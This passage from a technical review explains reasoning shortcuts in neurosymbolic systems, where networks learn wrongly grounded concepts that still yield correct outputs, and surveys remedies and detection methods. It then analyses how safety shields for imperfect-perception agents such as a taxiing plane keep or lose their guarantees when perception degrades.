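Reading each digit separately is not always enough, though. The survey gives the example of an addition system trained on only two sums, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. The network could fit both sums by reading every digit correctly, but it could also fit them by reading 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4, which gives 3 + 6 = 9 and 1 + 4 = 5. If the network has learned the second reading and is given a 2 and a 4, it outputs a 4 and a 3, and the system answers 7 instead of 6. The system fails on this new pairing even though the rule has not changed and the digits look the same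 as in training.

Marconato, Vergari and colleagues tested a larger version of this problem, with 16 of the 100 possible pairs of digits in the training data. Eight pairs contained only even digits and eight only odd ones, chosen so that the network could exchange the two groups and still get every sum right. They measured F1, which combines how many of a system's reports are right with how many of the true cases it finds. A perfect system scores 100%. The network trained with the semantic loss scored 99.3% on the sums and 0.2% on the digits, Logic Tensor Networks scored 98.1% and 0.3%, and DeepProbLog scored 85.1% and 0.1%. All three read the digits separately. They had consistently learned the wrong names for the digits rather than failing to recognise them, since random guessing would have named about one in ten correctly.

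A written rule can sometimes give correct outputs even when the concepts are wrong. In an example by Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, a system has to decide whether the sum of two digits is odd. The training data contain every kind of pair except an even digit followed by an odd one. A system that learns its own rule may reduce each digit to 1 if it is odd and 0 if it is even, then subtract the second from the first. This works on all the training pairs and fails on all the missing ones. With the same wrong concepts and the written rule "is the sum odd?", the system would get every pair right, because 0 + 1 is odd, but it still could not use those concepts to compute the sum itself.

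### Measurements on driving scenes

The main evidence from real images comes from BDD-OIA, a dashcam image dataset with about 16,000 training examples. Like Chen's driving test, it has 21 concepts and four actions. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues trained DeepProbLog on it in several ways and averaged the results over ten runs.

| Training | F1 on actions | F1 on concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Actions only | 71.4% | 39.4% |
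| Actions and concepts | 68.2% | 60.5% |
| Concepts only, with the rules applied afterwards | 64.8% | 60.3% |

The system with the worst-grounded concepts chose the best actions, so a developer who compared these systems by their actions, as developers usually do, would pick it. The researchers also found that for some actions, the system trained only on actions output the same concept vector for every scene.

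The theory describes systems that fit their training data perfectly, but the F1 on the test images was only 71.4%, so ordinary recognition errors probably explain part of the low concept score. Some of the concept labels were also poor, especially for left turns. BDD-OIA has no test set with changed conditions, so the experiment shows that the concepts were bad but not how much harm they would do elsewhere.

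Bortolotti and colleagues filled this gap with SDD-OIA, a set of rendered traffic scenes in rsbench with the same concepts and actions. Because they generated the scenes themselves, they could test the ambulance example directly. They trained each system ten times under the ordinary traffic rules and tested it under rules that let the vehicle cross red lights in an emergency.

| System | F1 on actions, ordinary rules | F1 on concepts | F1 on actions, ambulance rules |
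|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 80% | 49% | 62% |
| Logic Tensor Network | 82% | 46% | 72% |
| Concept bottleneck model | 60% | 61% | 45% |
| Plain network | 93% | 44% | 47% |
| Network using CLIP | 90% | 43% | 81% |

A concept bottleneck model has a layer of named concepts, but it learns how to get from concepts to output instead of using written rules. Here it also received concept labels for about 700 images. CLIP is an image model pretrained on captioned images. For the two systems without a concept layer, the researchers had to estimate the concepts from the networks' internal representations, so those concept scores are less reliable.

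Every system got worse under the ambulance rules. DeepProbLog lost 18 points, as one would expect if it had confused concepts that the new rules treat differently. It was still 15 points ahead of the plain network, which had led by 13 points under the ordinary rules. The plain network's results varied a lot between runs, but the reversal suggests that being able to replace a rule helps even when the concepts are poor.

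The network using CLIP scored highest under the ambulance rules, which is harder to explain because it has no written rule to replace. Presumably it did well because many test scenes require the same action under both sets of rules, or because its image features worked better on the new scenes. In either case, the drop in a system's score does not measure the harm from shortcuts alone. Isolating that harm would require also testing DeepProbLog with the true concepts as input, or with an extractor whose grounding the researchers had verified.

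Bortolotti and colleagues also provide a program, countrss, that counts admissible maps before training. It considers a narrower class of maps than the theorem does, so its counts are smaller. For three-digit XOR, it finds 24 maps when the training data contain every combination and 192 when they contain only one example, so the smaller data set leaves many more ways to get the right answers with the wrong concepts.

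### Learning one task after another

Shortcuts can also replace good concepts that a system has already learned. *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning* (Marconato, Bontempo and colleagues, 2023) studies systems that learn a sequence of tasks. Neural networks trained this way tend to forget earlier tasks, especially in the layers nearest the output. A reasoning layer helps because it replaces those layers with a written rule.

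But the extractor can still change. In one benchmark, illustrated with colours only, the system has to decide whether two objects have the same colour. The first task contains red and grey objects, and the second contains green and blue ones. A network can solve both with two colour names, using one for red and green and the other for grey and blue. It makes no mistakes on these tasks because a red object never appears next to a green one. If a later task contains such a pair, the system wrongly reports that the colours match.

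The constraint is weak. If four colour names are available and the system reads each object separately, red and grey need different names, which allows 4 × 3 = 12 choices. Green and blue also need different names, which allows another 12, so there are 12 × 12 = 144 admissible maps. Only 24 of them give all four colours different names, and the other 120 fail on some mixed pair.

Marconato, Bontempo and colleagues report that DeepProbLog learned good colour concepts in the first task and quickly lost them in the second. Replaying stored examples from the first task, the usual protection against forgetting, did not prevent this because the shortcut also gives the right answers on those examples. In their experiments, their own method, which preserves the concepts as well as the outputs, did better on past tasks and on tasks with new conditions than standard methods that preserve only the outputs.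 It used a small number of concept labels to learn the right concepts initially.

### If the outputs are right, does the grounding matter?

Defenders of these systems can reply that shortcuts do not violate any guarantee. Shortcuts preserve validity. They also preserve accuracy under training conditions, because a map that produced wrong outputs there would not count as a shortcut. Marconato and colleagues make the same point, concluding that shortcuts are not an issue for an application that needs only valid and accurate outputs.

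The reply also holds for some conditions outside training. If the training data contain every combination of concepts and the rule stays the same, an admissible map gives the right output for every combination. Snow can still make the network miss a pedestrian, but it can do the same to an extractor with the right grounding. A car that reports pedestrians as red lights still has to detect them in snow, and the name it gives them makes no difference under K.

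But accepting this reply means giving up most of the supposed benefits of an explicit reasoning layer, because rule changes, reuse and explanations all depend on what the concept names mean. Marconato and colleagues warn that if a developer later trains the shortcut car on a new rule about stop signs, the network may label stop signs "red light" as well.

Even formal verification, seemingly the strictest check available, has the same weakness. An engineer might use a verification tool to prove that the ambulance never goes when the network outputs "pedestrian". For the extractor that labels pedestrians as red lights, the proof succeeds on every possible input because that extractor never outputs "pedestrian".

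## Can wrongly learned concepts be prevented or detected?

A developer who wants to rely on a concept's name in a proof or a new rule has to make sure that the network learned the right concept. A shortcut can arise only when the rules give the same output for the wrong concepts as for the right ones, the training data lack any example that would separate them, the training objective rewards only correct outputs, and the network is flexible enough to learn the wrong grounding. Marconato and colleagues sort the known remedies by which of these four conditions they act on.

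### Changing the rules or the data

The car can confuse pedestrians with red lights because K treats them alike. Marconato and colleagues suggest adding the rule that red and green lights never appear together. A network that reports every pedestrian as a red light would then break this rule whenever someone crosses at a green light. But the green light has no effect on the action, so a flexible network can avoid breaking the rule by not reporting the green light in those scenes. If the network can learn any map, the new rule cuts the number of admissible maps from 186,624 to 4⁴ × 2² = 1,024, of which 1,023 are shortcuts. The same rule also caused the car to run a red light in the earlier example with glare. In other tasks, such as addition, no constraint can be added without changing the task itself.

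Training on several tasks that share concepts works like adding rules, because the same concepts have to satisfy every task. Suppose the developers train the car on both the ordinary rule and the ambulance rule, and the system is always correctly told whether there is an emergency. With the green light left out of the concepts, the ordinary rule alone has 27 admissible maps. Under both rules, a scene with only a red light requires "stop" normally and "go" in an emergency, and only one concept vector produces that pair of actions. The empty scene also has only one possible vector. A pedestrian means "stop" in both tasks, with or without a red light, so those two scenes can each map to either of two vectors. That leaves four maps. Three of them are shortcuts, but they misreport the red light only when there is a pedestrian, which doesn't change the action in either task.

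This is a large improvement, but the developers had to know the ambulance rule at training time and collect correct actions for it. A separate reasoning layer was attractive partly because developers could add such rules later.

The second task also has to be well chosen. The earlier addition system, trained on 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5, could read 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4. That reading fails if the system must also output whether the first digit is larger, but it could still pass by reading 3 as 4 and 2 as 1 instead. Marconato and colleagues write that requiring the product as well as the sum leaves only the correct reading. That isn't quite right for these two examples, because swapping 4 with 5, or 2 with 3, changes neither the sum nor the product. Adding a third example, 5 and 3 with sum 8 and product 15, would rule out the swaps.

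Better data can sometimes prevent a network from learning wrong concepts, even with a single task. If the developers add 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 to the two original sums, 5 + 5 = 10 forces the network to read 5 correctly, and the correct readings of 4, 3 and 2 then follow.

### Checking whether the concepts are fixed

*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* turns this kind of argument into a procedure that a developer can run before training. A solver searches for every way of naming the network's outputs that satisfies all the constraints. In one example, four symbols stand for the digits 0 to 3, and the constraints require the first and fourth to add up to 3, as well as the second and third. Eight one-to-one namings fit. Labelling the first symbol as 0 forces the fourth to be 3 and leaves two namings, and labelling the second symbol leaves one, so two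 well-chosen labels are enough. If there are k wrong namings, a procedure that adds one label at a time removes them all in at most k rounds.

The paper proves that the check is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast on all large sets of constraints. There is also no easy substitute, such as testing whether any two names can be swapped. Suppose the constraints require each of three symbols to be one more than the last, counting 0, 1, 2 and then 0 again. Swapping any two names breaks a constraint, but shifting all three names by one satisfies every constraint.

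The proof also depends on what the developer assumes about the network. The MNIST-Half benchmark trains on four sums of handwritten digits: 0 + 0, 0 + 1, 2 + 3 and 2 + 4. According to the paper, these sums determine all five digits if the network gives each digit a different label, but ordinary training doesn't ensure that it will. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (Takemura and Inoue, 2026) drops this assumption and counts three ways of reading the digits that fit the sums. One wrong reading takes 2 as 3, 3 as 2 and 4 as 3.

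Takemura and Inoue then tested what systems actually learn. Their own system writes the rules as a matrix whose columns refer to statements such as "these two images are a 2 and a 3". This lets training trace a broken rule back to the network outputs that caused it. With the four original sums, the system classified 41.1% of the test digits correctly. Zeros and ones make up about 41% of the standard test images of these five digits, so the network had probably learned those two and misclassified the rest.

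Adding the sum 0 + 2 = 2 to the training data leaves only the correct reading, but accuracy rose to just 68.3%. It reached 99.5% once the data also included 0 + 3 and 0 + 4. NeurASP reached 97.4% with only 0 + 2 added. Having only one solution therefore doesn't ensure that training will find it, at least not quickly.

DeepProbLog scored 0.2% however many sums the researchers added. It must have failed to fit its training data, because all three readings that fit the original sums get 0 and 1 right, and a system that had learned any of them would score at least 41%. The researchers attribute the low score to DeepProbLog being stuck in a shortcut, but the comparison is weak evidence of how prone it is to shortcuts.

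### Changing the training objective

The most direct remedy is to label concepts and penalise the network for getting them wrong. Labelling every possible combination of concepts rules out shortcuts, but 21 yes-or-no concepts allow about two million combinations. A flexible network can be right on the labelled combinations and still be wrong on the others.

Reconstruction needs no labels. A second network, the decoder, redraws the input from the concepts, and training penalises the difference. If the extractor maps both 2 and 4 to the concept 3, the decoder lacks the information to draw the right one. Reconstruction therefore excludes groundings that merge visibly different things, including both wrong readings in MNIST-Half. It cannot exclude a grounding that only swaps names, because a decoder can learn to draw a 1 whenever the concept is 0. Swaps are easy to repair, since a few labelled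 images show the developer how to rename the concepts, but renaming cannot repair merged concepts because the information that separated them is gone.

The decoder increases the computation needed for training, and redrawing a street scene is much harder than redrawing a digit. Contrastive learning has a similar effect without a decoder. It trains the network to assign the same concepts to slightly altered copies of an image and different concepts to different images. Entropy maximisation needs even less computation and pushes the network to use all its concepts about equally often. Neither method has been proven to remove shortcuts.

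Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, compare several of these methods with one of their own. Their network turns each image into an embedding, a list of numbers that places it as a point in space. For every concept, they average the embeddings of a few labelled examples to get a prototype. The probability that image x shows concept k then depends on the squared distance d_k from the image to each prototype:

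p(k | x) = exp(−d_k) / Σ_j exp(−d_j)

Training still enforces the rules, but it now moves an unlabelled image mainly towards prototypes that are already close to it. When an ordinary network learns from unlabelled examples, nothing pulls them towards the labelled ones in this way.

The main test was the previous section's addition task in which networks could swap the even and odd digits. The table gives F1 on the digits.

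| Remedy | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 4% | 5% |
| Reconstruction | 7% | 1% | 5% |
| Entropy | 1% | 1% | 55% |
| Labels for every 4 and 9 | 1% | 22% | 12% |
| Entropy and labels | 96% | 31% | 98% |
| All three | 98% | 35% | 95% |
| Prototypes, one labelled image per digit | 96% | 98% | 95% |

Reconstruction is supposed to discourage networks from merging digits, but networks trained with reconstruction alone still left about 70% of the digit names unused, so they must have merged many digits. The proof that merging is penalised applies only to networks that minimise the whole objective, which these evidently did not. Andolfi and Giunchiglia write that the older remedies match prototypes only when all three are combined, but in their figures, entropy and labels were enough for two of the three systems.

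Prototypes reached 96% with only ten labelled images. Part of the gain comes from having a label for every digit. DeepProbLog's ordinary network reached 55% after pretraining on the same ten images and more than 150 altered copies. On Kand-Logic, a task with coloured shapes, the pretraining method scored 91%, close to the 94% for prototypes. Leaving out the label for one concept on that task reduced the prototype score to 65%, and leaving out two reduced it to 42%.

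Real driving images were much harder. With 126 dashcam images labelled for all 21 concepts, prototypes raised DeepProbLog's concept F1 from 8% to 16%, and the variation between runs was about as large as the scores. Andolfi and Giunchiglia prove that labelling one example per concept removes as many shortcuts as labelling every image, but they assume that all images of a concept lie closest to the same prototype. This is plausible for a handwritten 7 but less so for pedestrians, who look very different depending on their distance and whether it is day or night.

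A network can also satisfy some training objectives without learning the intended concept. Takemura and Inoue removed the labels from all images of 6 and instead supplied the rule that an image is a 6 if it looks like a 9 when turned upside down. A network can satisfy this rule by never classifying an upside-down image as a 9. DeepProbLog, NeurASP and the semantic loss largely did so, and recognised none of the sixes. The matrix system recognised 92.3% and DeepStochLog, a system based on probabilistic grammars, 97.7%. How a system turns rules into a training signal can therefore strongly affect what it learns, even though it doesn't change which deterministic shortcuts fit the data.

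### Restricting what the network can learn

Reading each digit separately removed every shortcut in the earlier addition and three-digit XOR experiments. This method needs no labels and works equally well in the driving example. Suppose one network receives only the traffic light as input and outputs "red light" or nothing, while another receives only the road and outputs "pedestrian" or nothing. In an empty scene at a green light, both must output nothing, or the car would stop. If only a red light is present, the first network must detect it because the second has no access to it, and the second must detect a lone pedestrian for the same reason. This leaves only the correct map of the 27.

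Marconato and colleagues note that separating the objects in an image requires either hand-drawn boxes, which are rarely available, or an object detector, which makes its own mistakes. Software that reliably separates traffic lights from the road has also already solved much of the problem. Separation does not help with concepts that belong to the same object, such as its shape and colour, and in the survey's overview it failed to remove all shortcuts on a task with coloured shapes.

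### Detecting shortcuts after training

When remedies are too expensive, a developer can still try to find out which concepts to distrust. The counting program from the previous section and the solver-based check assess only the task, so neither shows what a particular network has learned. The surest way to find out is to label the concepts in a sample of images and compare the labels with the network's predictions. This test takes a few hundred labels, far fewer than are needed to rule out every shortcut in training.

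Without labels, the developer can train several systems and check whether their concepts agree. If the rules and data determine a concept, every system that fits them perfectly must classify it the same way. Otherwise, one system may classify pedestrians as red lights while another classifies red lights as pedestrians. Disagreement between well-trained systems is therefore a sign of shortcuts, but agreement proves little because all the systems may have learned the same shortcut.

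BEARS, a method published in 2024, makes this more reliable by training five to ten extractors with an extra penalty for similarity and averaging their outputs. Concepts that the task fixes keep a high probability, while ambiguous ones get intermediate probabilities. Marconato and colleagues report that this identifies the affected concepts better than other measures of a network's uncertainty, though several of them also developed the method.

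A single ordinary system rarely gives this warning. It tends to be very confident about badly grounded concepts, partly because of how developers build it.

### Why independent concepts hide the doubt

Suppose a scene contains a pedestrian and no red light, and the system has learned only from correct actions under K, so it cannot know which of the two names to use. Ignoring the possibility that both are present, a fair report would split the probability evenly:

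| Concept vector | Fair report | Independent concepts at 0.5 each | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian only | 0.5 | 0.25 | stop |
| Red light only | 0.5 | 0.25 | stop |
| Both | 0 | 0.25 | stop |
| Neither | 0 | 0.25 | go |

A fair report would give "stop" a probability of 1 even though the name is uncertain. But most extractors output a separate probability for each concept, and the reasoning layer multiplies these as if the concepts were independent. If each of the two concepts has a probability of 0.5, an empty road gets a probability of 0.25, so the probability of "stop" falls to 0.75.

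Training penalises this uncertainty. The loss for this scene is −log 0.75, or about 0.29, whereas a network that assigns probability 1 to a red light has a loss of zero. If the two concepts are treated as independent, with probabilities a and b, the probability of "stop" is 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b), which equals 1 only if a or b equals 1. To fit the data perfectly, the network therefore has to assign probability 1 to at least one concept, even though the data don't determine which. According to Marconato and colleagues, van Krieken and others proved in 2025 that the independence assumption has this effect for most reasoning layers.

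BEARS avoids the problem by averaging whole concept vectors. If one extractor assigns probability 1 to "red light only" and another assigns probability 1 to "pedestrian only", their average is the fair report in the table. Averaging each concept separately and then multiplying would again give some probability to an empty road. NeSyDM, a newer method, needs only one extractor, which fills in the concepts in steps. It can first set "pedestrian" to true with a probability of 0.5, then set "red light" to the opposite value. Marconato and colleagues say NeSyDM matches or beats BEARS, including on concept accuracy under distribution shift.

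The benefit appears when the rule changes. In an emergency, the ambulance that confidently reports a red light assigns "go" a probability of 1 and drives at the pedestrian. With the fair report, "go" and "stop" each get 0.5, and a safeguard can slow the vehicle down. However, this system is equally uncertain at an ordinary red light, so the ambulance would slow down there too. Knowing about the ambiguity doesn't resolve it, but it shows the developer which concepts to label first. Marconato and colleagues report that this approach needs fewer labels than choosing them by an ordinary system's uncertainty.

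### Do pretrained models already have the right concepts?

Vision-language models learn from huge numbers of captioned images. A caption that mentions a pedestrian usually accompanies a picture of one, and the same word has to apply to pedestrians on streets, on beaches and in paintings. This resembles labelling concepts and training on many tasks at once, and Marconato and colleagues expect models trained this way to separate at least basic concepts such as colours and shapes.

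A developer who leaves such a model unchanged and only adds rules to it also avoids the usual cause of shortcuts, because nothing trains the concepts to fit the outputs. The concepts can still be wrong. The survey cites two 2025 studies, by Debole and others and by Wüst and others, in which pretrained models failed to identify some basic visual concepts. Chen's pretrained extractor had similar trouble with driving scenes. Unlike shortcuts, these recognition errors show up in the task accuracy.

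Shortcuts could return if the developer then trains the model on correct actions. The pretrained meanings are a good starting point, but under K nothing would keep the model from drifting from them. A related failure can occur without any training. Stein and others (2025), also cited in the survey, asked language models to invent concepts and write programs that use them, and some of the concepts were poorly grounded even though the answers were accurate.

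Marconato and colleagues cite no direct test of whether pretrained models have reasoning shortcuts and call the question open. The closest result comes from the earlier traffic experiment, where the network using CLIP had an estimated concept score no better than those of the systems without it. A clearer test would measure a pretrained extractor's concepts before and after training it through K on actions alone.

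### Correct concepts in new conditions

All these remedies aim to ground concepts correctly under the training conditions. A well-grounded concept can still fail under other conditions, as the prototype formula shows. Suppose a sunny image of a pedestrian has a squared distance of 1 from the "pedestrian" prototype and 3 from "no pedestrian". The formula gives "pedestrian" a probability of 0.88. If snow changes the squared distances to 2.5 and 2, the probability drops to 0.38 and the system misses the pedestrian.

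The network is unsure in that case, but it can also be confident about an image far from everything it was trained on. Suppose the image's squared distance is 104 from the "pedestrian" prototype and 100 from the "no pedestrian" prototype. The probabilities depend only on the difference between these distances, so "no pedestrian" gets a probability of 0.98. A developer could add an alarm for images that are far from every prototype, but it would miss a snowy pedestrian that the network places close to the wrong one. An ensemble can also fail, because extractors that were all trained on sunny images can all miss the same person.

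## Can a safety shield keep its guarantee when perception gets worse?

A shield is a reasoning layer that covers a whole sequence of decisions rather than a single one. It blocks actions that would make a dangerous outcome too likely. Like the rules in K, it depends on the extractor's output, so it can also fail when the extractor misses a pedestrian in snow.

### From a model to a table of allowed actions

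To build a shield, a developer has to specify the states the system can be in, the probability of each next state after each action (the dynamics), and which states are unsafe. Software then computes a table of the actions allowed in each true state.

*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a plane that must follow the centreline of a taxiway. Its state consists of two concepts, position (five values) and heading (three values). At every step the plane moves forward, and its controller chooses to go straight, left or right. Because of wind and mechanical errors, the plane carries out the chosen action 90% of the time and each of the other two 5% of the time. A run fails if the plane leaves the taxiway or turns too far.

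If the plane is at the far left and pointing left, going straight takes it off the taxiway and another left turn rotates it too far. Only a right turn can avoid failure, but the plane carries out a right turn only 90% of the time, so even the safest choice has a 10% chance of immediate failure.

For each state s and action a, the shield computes σ(s, a). This is the probability of reaching an unsafe state within a fixed number of steps if the plane takes action a now and then behaves as safely as possible. The shield allows the action if σ(s, a) ≤ λ, where λ is a limit on risk that the developer chooses. Scarbro and colleagues prove that, over n steps,

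P(reaching an unsafe state) ≤ 1 − (1 − λ)^n

The theorem assumes that the model of the dynamics is correct, that the extractor always outputs the true state, that the run starts in a state with at least one allowed action, and that it never reaches a safe state with no allowed action. Then each step preserves safety with probability at least 1 − λ, so a run of n steps stays safe with probability at least (1 − λ)ⁿ.

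A small risk per step accumulates over many steps. With λ = 0.01, the bound on the chance of failure over 100 steps is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. To keep the total risk over those steps below 1%, the developer would need a λ of about 0.0001. The paper's experiments used limits between 0.1 and 0.3, and even 0.1 would allow up to a 96% chance of failure over 30 steps.

The researchers use a two-state example to show that no better bound holds for every system, although this one looks pessimistic. In the safe state, the agent can either stay safe or take an action that fails with probability λ. The shield allows the risky action because, under σ, the agent is assumed to behave safely afterwards. An agent that takes the risky action at every step reaches the bound exactly. Looking further ahead would not change what the shield allows.

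The condition about states without allowed actions is also hard to meet. In the far-left state, a shield with λ = 0.01 would allow no action, since even the safest has a 10% risk. Scarbro and colleagues call such states stuck. Some earlier shields avoided stuck states by comparing each action with the safest one available. But the safest action can be very dangerous, so those shields put no limit on the overall risk.

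A fixed λ provides that limit, but nothing limits how often the system gets stuck. For example, a shield that looks five steps ahead could let a robot enter a dead end where it is certain to fail after seven steps. A few steps later, every action would exceed the limit, leaving the robot stuck.

### What one misreading does

The table lists actions by true state, but in use the extractor supplies the state. Suppose the plane is at the far left pointing left, and the extractor reports that it is at the far right pointing right. A shield that looks one step ahead and accepts a 10% risk then allows only a left turn. From the plane's true position and heading, a left turn fails 95% of the time and a right turn 10%. The shield therefore blocks the only action likely to help, even though it follows its table exactly.

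### Reporting a set of states

Scarbro and colleagues address this problem by using conformal prediction, which makes the extractor output a set of possible states instead of one. The developer uses labelled images held out of training to set a cut-off on the network's scores, so that the set contains the true state with at least a chosen probability, such as 95%. The conformal shield allows an action only if the table allows it for every state in the set. In the example, a set that contained both the far-left and the far-right state would leave no allowed action, so the plane would be stuck rather than forced to turn the wrong way.

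The 95% figure requires the calibration images and the images in use to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would make no statistical difference. Fog breaks this condition if the calibration images were clear. The figure is also an average over images, so the sets could almost always contain the true state in easy positions but do so much less often in difficult ones.

The shield can itself break the condition that calibration images come from the same distribution as those seen in operation. The researchers calibrated their network on images from a simulated robot placed at random on a taxiway, but a plane under control visits some positions far more often than others. They explain that the guarantee they want for a single decision would follow easily if the calibration images came from the shielded system's own runs. They suggest collecting new images with the shielded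 plane, recalibrating and repeating, but leave to future work whether this would establish the guarantee. The abstract's phrase "resulting in local safety" is therefore stronger than what has been proved, and the theorem for whole runs applies only when perception is perfect.

In simulation, requiring a higher probability made the sets larger, which reduced failures but left the plane stuck more often. At 95%, the plane completed more runs than it did with an ordinary shield that relied on a single reported state. At 99% and 99.5%, it got stuck so often that it completed fewer runs than with the ordinary shield.

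### Two ways for perception to change

A new controller can lower an extractor's overall accuracy without changing its accuracy in any particular state. Suppose the extractor is right 99% of the time near the centreline and 80% of the time at the edge. Overall accuracy is 97.1% if the plane spends 90% of its time near the centreline and the rest at the edge, but falls to 89.5% if a new controller makes the plane spend half its time at the edge.

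In *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro and Mangal (2026) call this control-based shift and distinguish it from deployment shift, in which the misreading rates change. (A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a model of an agent that cannot observe the true state directly.) A record of how often the extractor gives each output in each true state remains correct under control-based shift, but a deployment shift such as fog could make every entry wrong.

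Their interval shield uses such a record. The developer estimates the rates from a limited number of labelled images, so the shield gives each rate a lower and an upper limit. It then tracks its belief, the probability it assigns to each state given all the actions and outputs so far. Because the rates are uncertain, it has to keep a range of beliefs.

The paper works through an example with two states, which could be the plane being left or right of the centreline. Before the next image, the shield's probability b for "left" is between 0.4 and 0.6. The extractor then outputs "left". It does this with a probability v of 0.7 to 0.9 when the plane really is on the left, and a probability w of 0.2 to 0.4 when it is on the right. The updated probability is

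b′ = b × v / (b × v + (1 − b) × w)

The lowest value is 0.28/0.52, or about 0.54, when b = 0.4, v = 0.7 and w = 0.4. The highest is about 0.87. If a right turn is safe only when the plane is on the left, the shield compares the lowest value with a threshold β. It allows the turn if β is 0.5 and blocks it if β is 0.6.

With more states, the exact range of beliefs soon becomes too complicated to compute. The interval shield therefore keeps an upper and a lower limit for each state's probability and updates these limits by solving a series of optimisation problems. The resulting range is wider than the exact one, which can make the shield block an action that is safe enough but cannot make it allow one that fails the test.

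Scarbro and Mangal prove that if the true rates lie within the intervals, each action the shield allows has a probability of at least β of also being allowed by the perfect-perception table. If every action in the table keeps the system safe for one more step with probability at least γ, a run of H steps stays safe with probability at least (βγ)^H. The intervals contain all the true rates with a separate probability, such as 95%, over random labelled samples.

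This bound shrinks as quickly as the earlier one. In the paper's case studies γ is 1, so with β = 0.95 the shield guarantees only a 36% chance of staying safe for 20 steps. A 99% guarantee would require β to be about 0.9995, and few actions would pass that test when perception is unreliable.

### Ignoring the rates altogether

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) had already presented a shield that needs no rates. It tracks only which states are possible, so it treats a state with a probability of one in ten thousand the same as one with a probability of one half. In return, its guarantee is much stronger. If the run starts from a set of states where the agent can be kept safe, an agent that obeys the shield has zero probability of ever entering an unsafe state.

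This guarantee requires the model to include every possible transition, though it may also include impossible ones. A shield that only avoids danger may block every action, so Carr and colleagues also require that the agent can still reach its goal. The model must then include every possible transition and no others, because an impossible one could make a dead end look like a route to the goal.

### How the shields perform

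Scarbro and Mangal compared the shields on four simulated systems. TaxiNet is the taxiing plane, with 16 states and misreading rates from a real vision network. Obstacle has 50 states and simulates a robot crossing a grid, but the robot's perception has only three possible outputs. CartPole has 82 states and simulates balancing a pole on a moving cart. Refuel has 344 states and simulates a robot on a grid that must not hit an obstacle or run out of fuel, and cannot directly observe whether it is about to do either.

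The table gives the percentage of runs that failed, got stuck or finished safely, with each shield at the setting that produced the fewest failures. Each result comes from 200 runs of 15 to 30 steps. The "single belief" shield uses one best estimate of each rate instead of an interval. The "sampled" shield tracks up to 500 beliefs from within the range, which is faster but can miss the worst one, so the proof doesn't cover this shield.

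| System | Interval shield | Sampled | Single belief | Carr and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TaxiNet | 25.5 / 21.5 / 53 | 26.5 / 26.5 / 47 | 35.5 / 15.5 / 49 | 9 / 91 / 0 |
| Obstacle | 5.5 / 80.5 / 14 | 8.5 / 86 / 5.5 | 16 / 52.5 / 31.5 | 1 / 99 / 0 |
| CartPole | too slow | 0.5 / 0 / 99.5 | 1.5 / 0 / 98.5 | 1.5 / 0 / 98.5 |
| Refuel | too slow | 0 / 100 / 0 | 0 / 84 / 16 | too many cases |

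On CartPole, a single output almost identifies the state, so all the shields that could run did well. On TaxiNet and Obstacle, the interval shield failed less often than the single-belief shield, though chance could explain part of the small difference on TaxiNet. Carr and colleagues' shield blocked nearly every action on both. On TaxiNet, the researchers found no set of possible states from which it could guarantee safety, so its guarantee never applied.

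The ranking also depends on how bad it is to get stuck. When each shield was set to finish as many runs safely as possible, the single-belief shield finished 63% on TaxiNet and the interval shield 53%. On Refuel, a shield that considered only the latest output finished 97% of runs safely and failed in 3%. Unlike a plane in the air, a plane on a taxiway can usually stop when it is stuck, so its developer might accept many stuck runs to avoid a few failures.

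In a separate TaxiNet comparison based on simulated images, the conformal shield was tested with sets that contained the true state 99.5% of the time. With these sets, 12.5% of runs failed, 85.5% got stuck and only 2% finished safely. When the sets contained the true state 95% of the time, no run got stuck, but 75% failed. At its lowest-failure setting, the interval shield failed in 32% of runs, got stuck in 46% and finished safely in 22%. Scarbro and Mangal attribute the conformal shield's results to the fact that it does not use earlier outputs or the probability of each state.

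Computing time limits the interval shield to small systems. On TaxiNet it took 83 milliseconds per decision, compared with 21 milliseconds for the sampled version and about 9 microseconds for the single-belief shield. Carr and colleagues' shield makes decisions quickly, but the developer must first analyse every reachable set of possible states, and Refuel had too many.

In all of these runs, the simulator kept the misreading rates inside the intervals, even in a harsher version of the test that searched for the most harmful rates. In that version, the interval shield's failures on TaxiNet rose only to 27%. The results therefore show how well the shields handle uncertainty about a rate within its interval, but not what happens when conditions push the rate outside it.

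### Fog

Scarbro and Mangal use Clopper–Pearson intervals, which contain every miss rate reasonably compatible with the number of misses observed. If a car's extractor misses the pedestrian in 20 of 1,000 labelled images, the interval runs from about 1.2% to 3.1%. There would be only a 2.5% chance of 20 or more misses if the true rate were at the lower limit, and the same chance of 20 or fewer if it were at the upper limit.

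Now fog raises the real miss rate to 15%. Suppose the shield has so far given a pedestrian on the crossing a probability of 0.3, and the extractor reports that there is none. If the extractor never reports a pedestrian on an empty crossing, and misses real ones at rate m, the probability of a pedestrian becomes

0.3m / (0.3m + 0.7)

At the upper limit of 3.1%, the probability of a pedestrian is 1.3%. The shield therefore calculates that driving on is safe with a probability of at least 98.7%, and with β = 0.95 it lets the car continue. At the real rate of 15%, the probability of a pedestrian is 6.0%, so driving on is safe with a probability of 94.0%, which is below β, and the shield should have blocked it.

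A second image can make the shield's error worse, because the model assumes that misreadings in successive images are independent given the true state. After two reports of an empty crossing, the shield would calculate the probability of a pedestrian as 0.04% at most. But fog that hides someone in one image will probably hide them in the next. If it hides the same people in both, the real probability is still 6.0%.

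The theorem remains true because it only covers rates within the intervals. The 95% confidence doesn't cover the change in conditions, because it only allows for chance in the choice of labelled images, all of which came from the old conditions. A developer who wants all the intervals to hold at once needs wider ones. With 256 combinations of state and output, as in TaxiNet, the interval for the pedestrian would grow to roughly 0.7% to 4.2%, which is still far below 15%.

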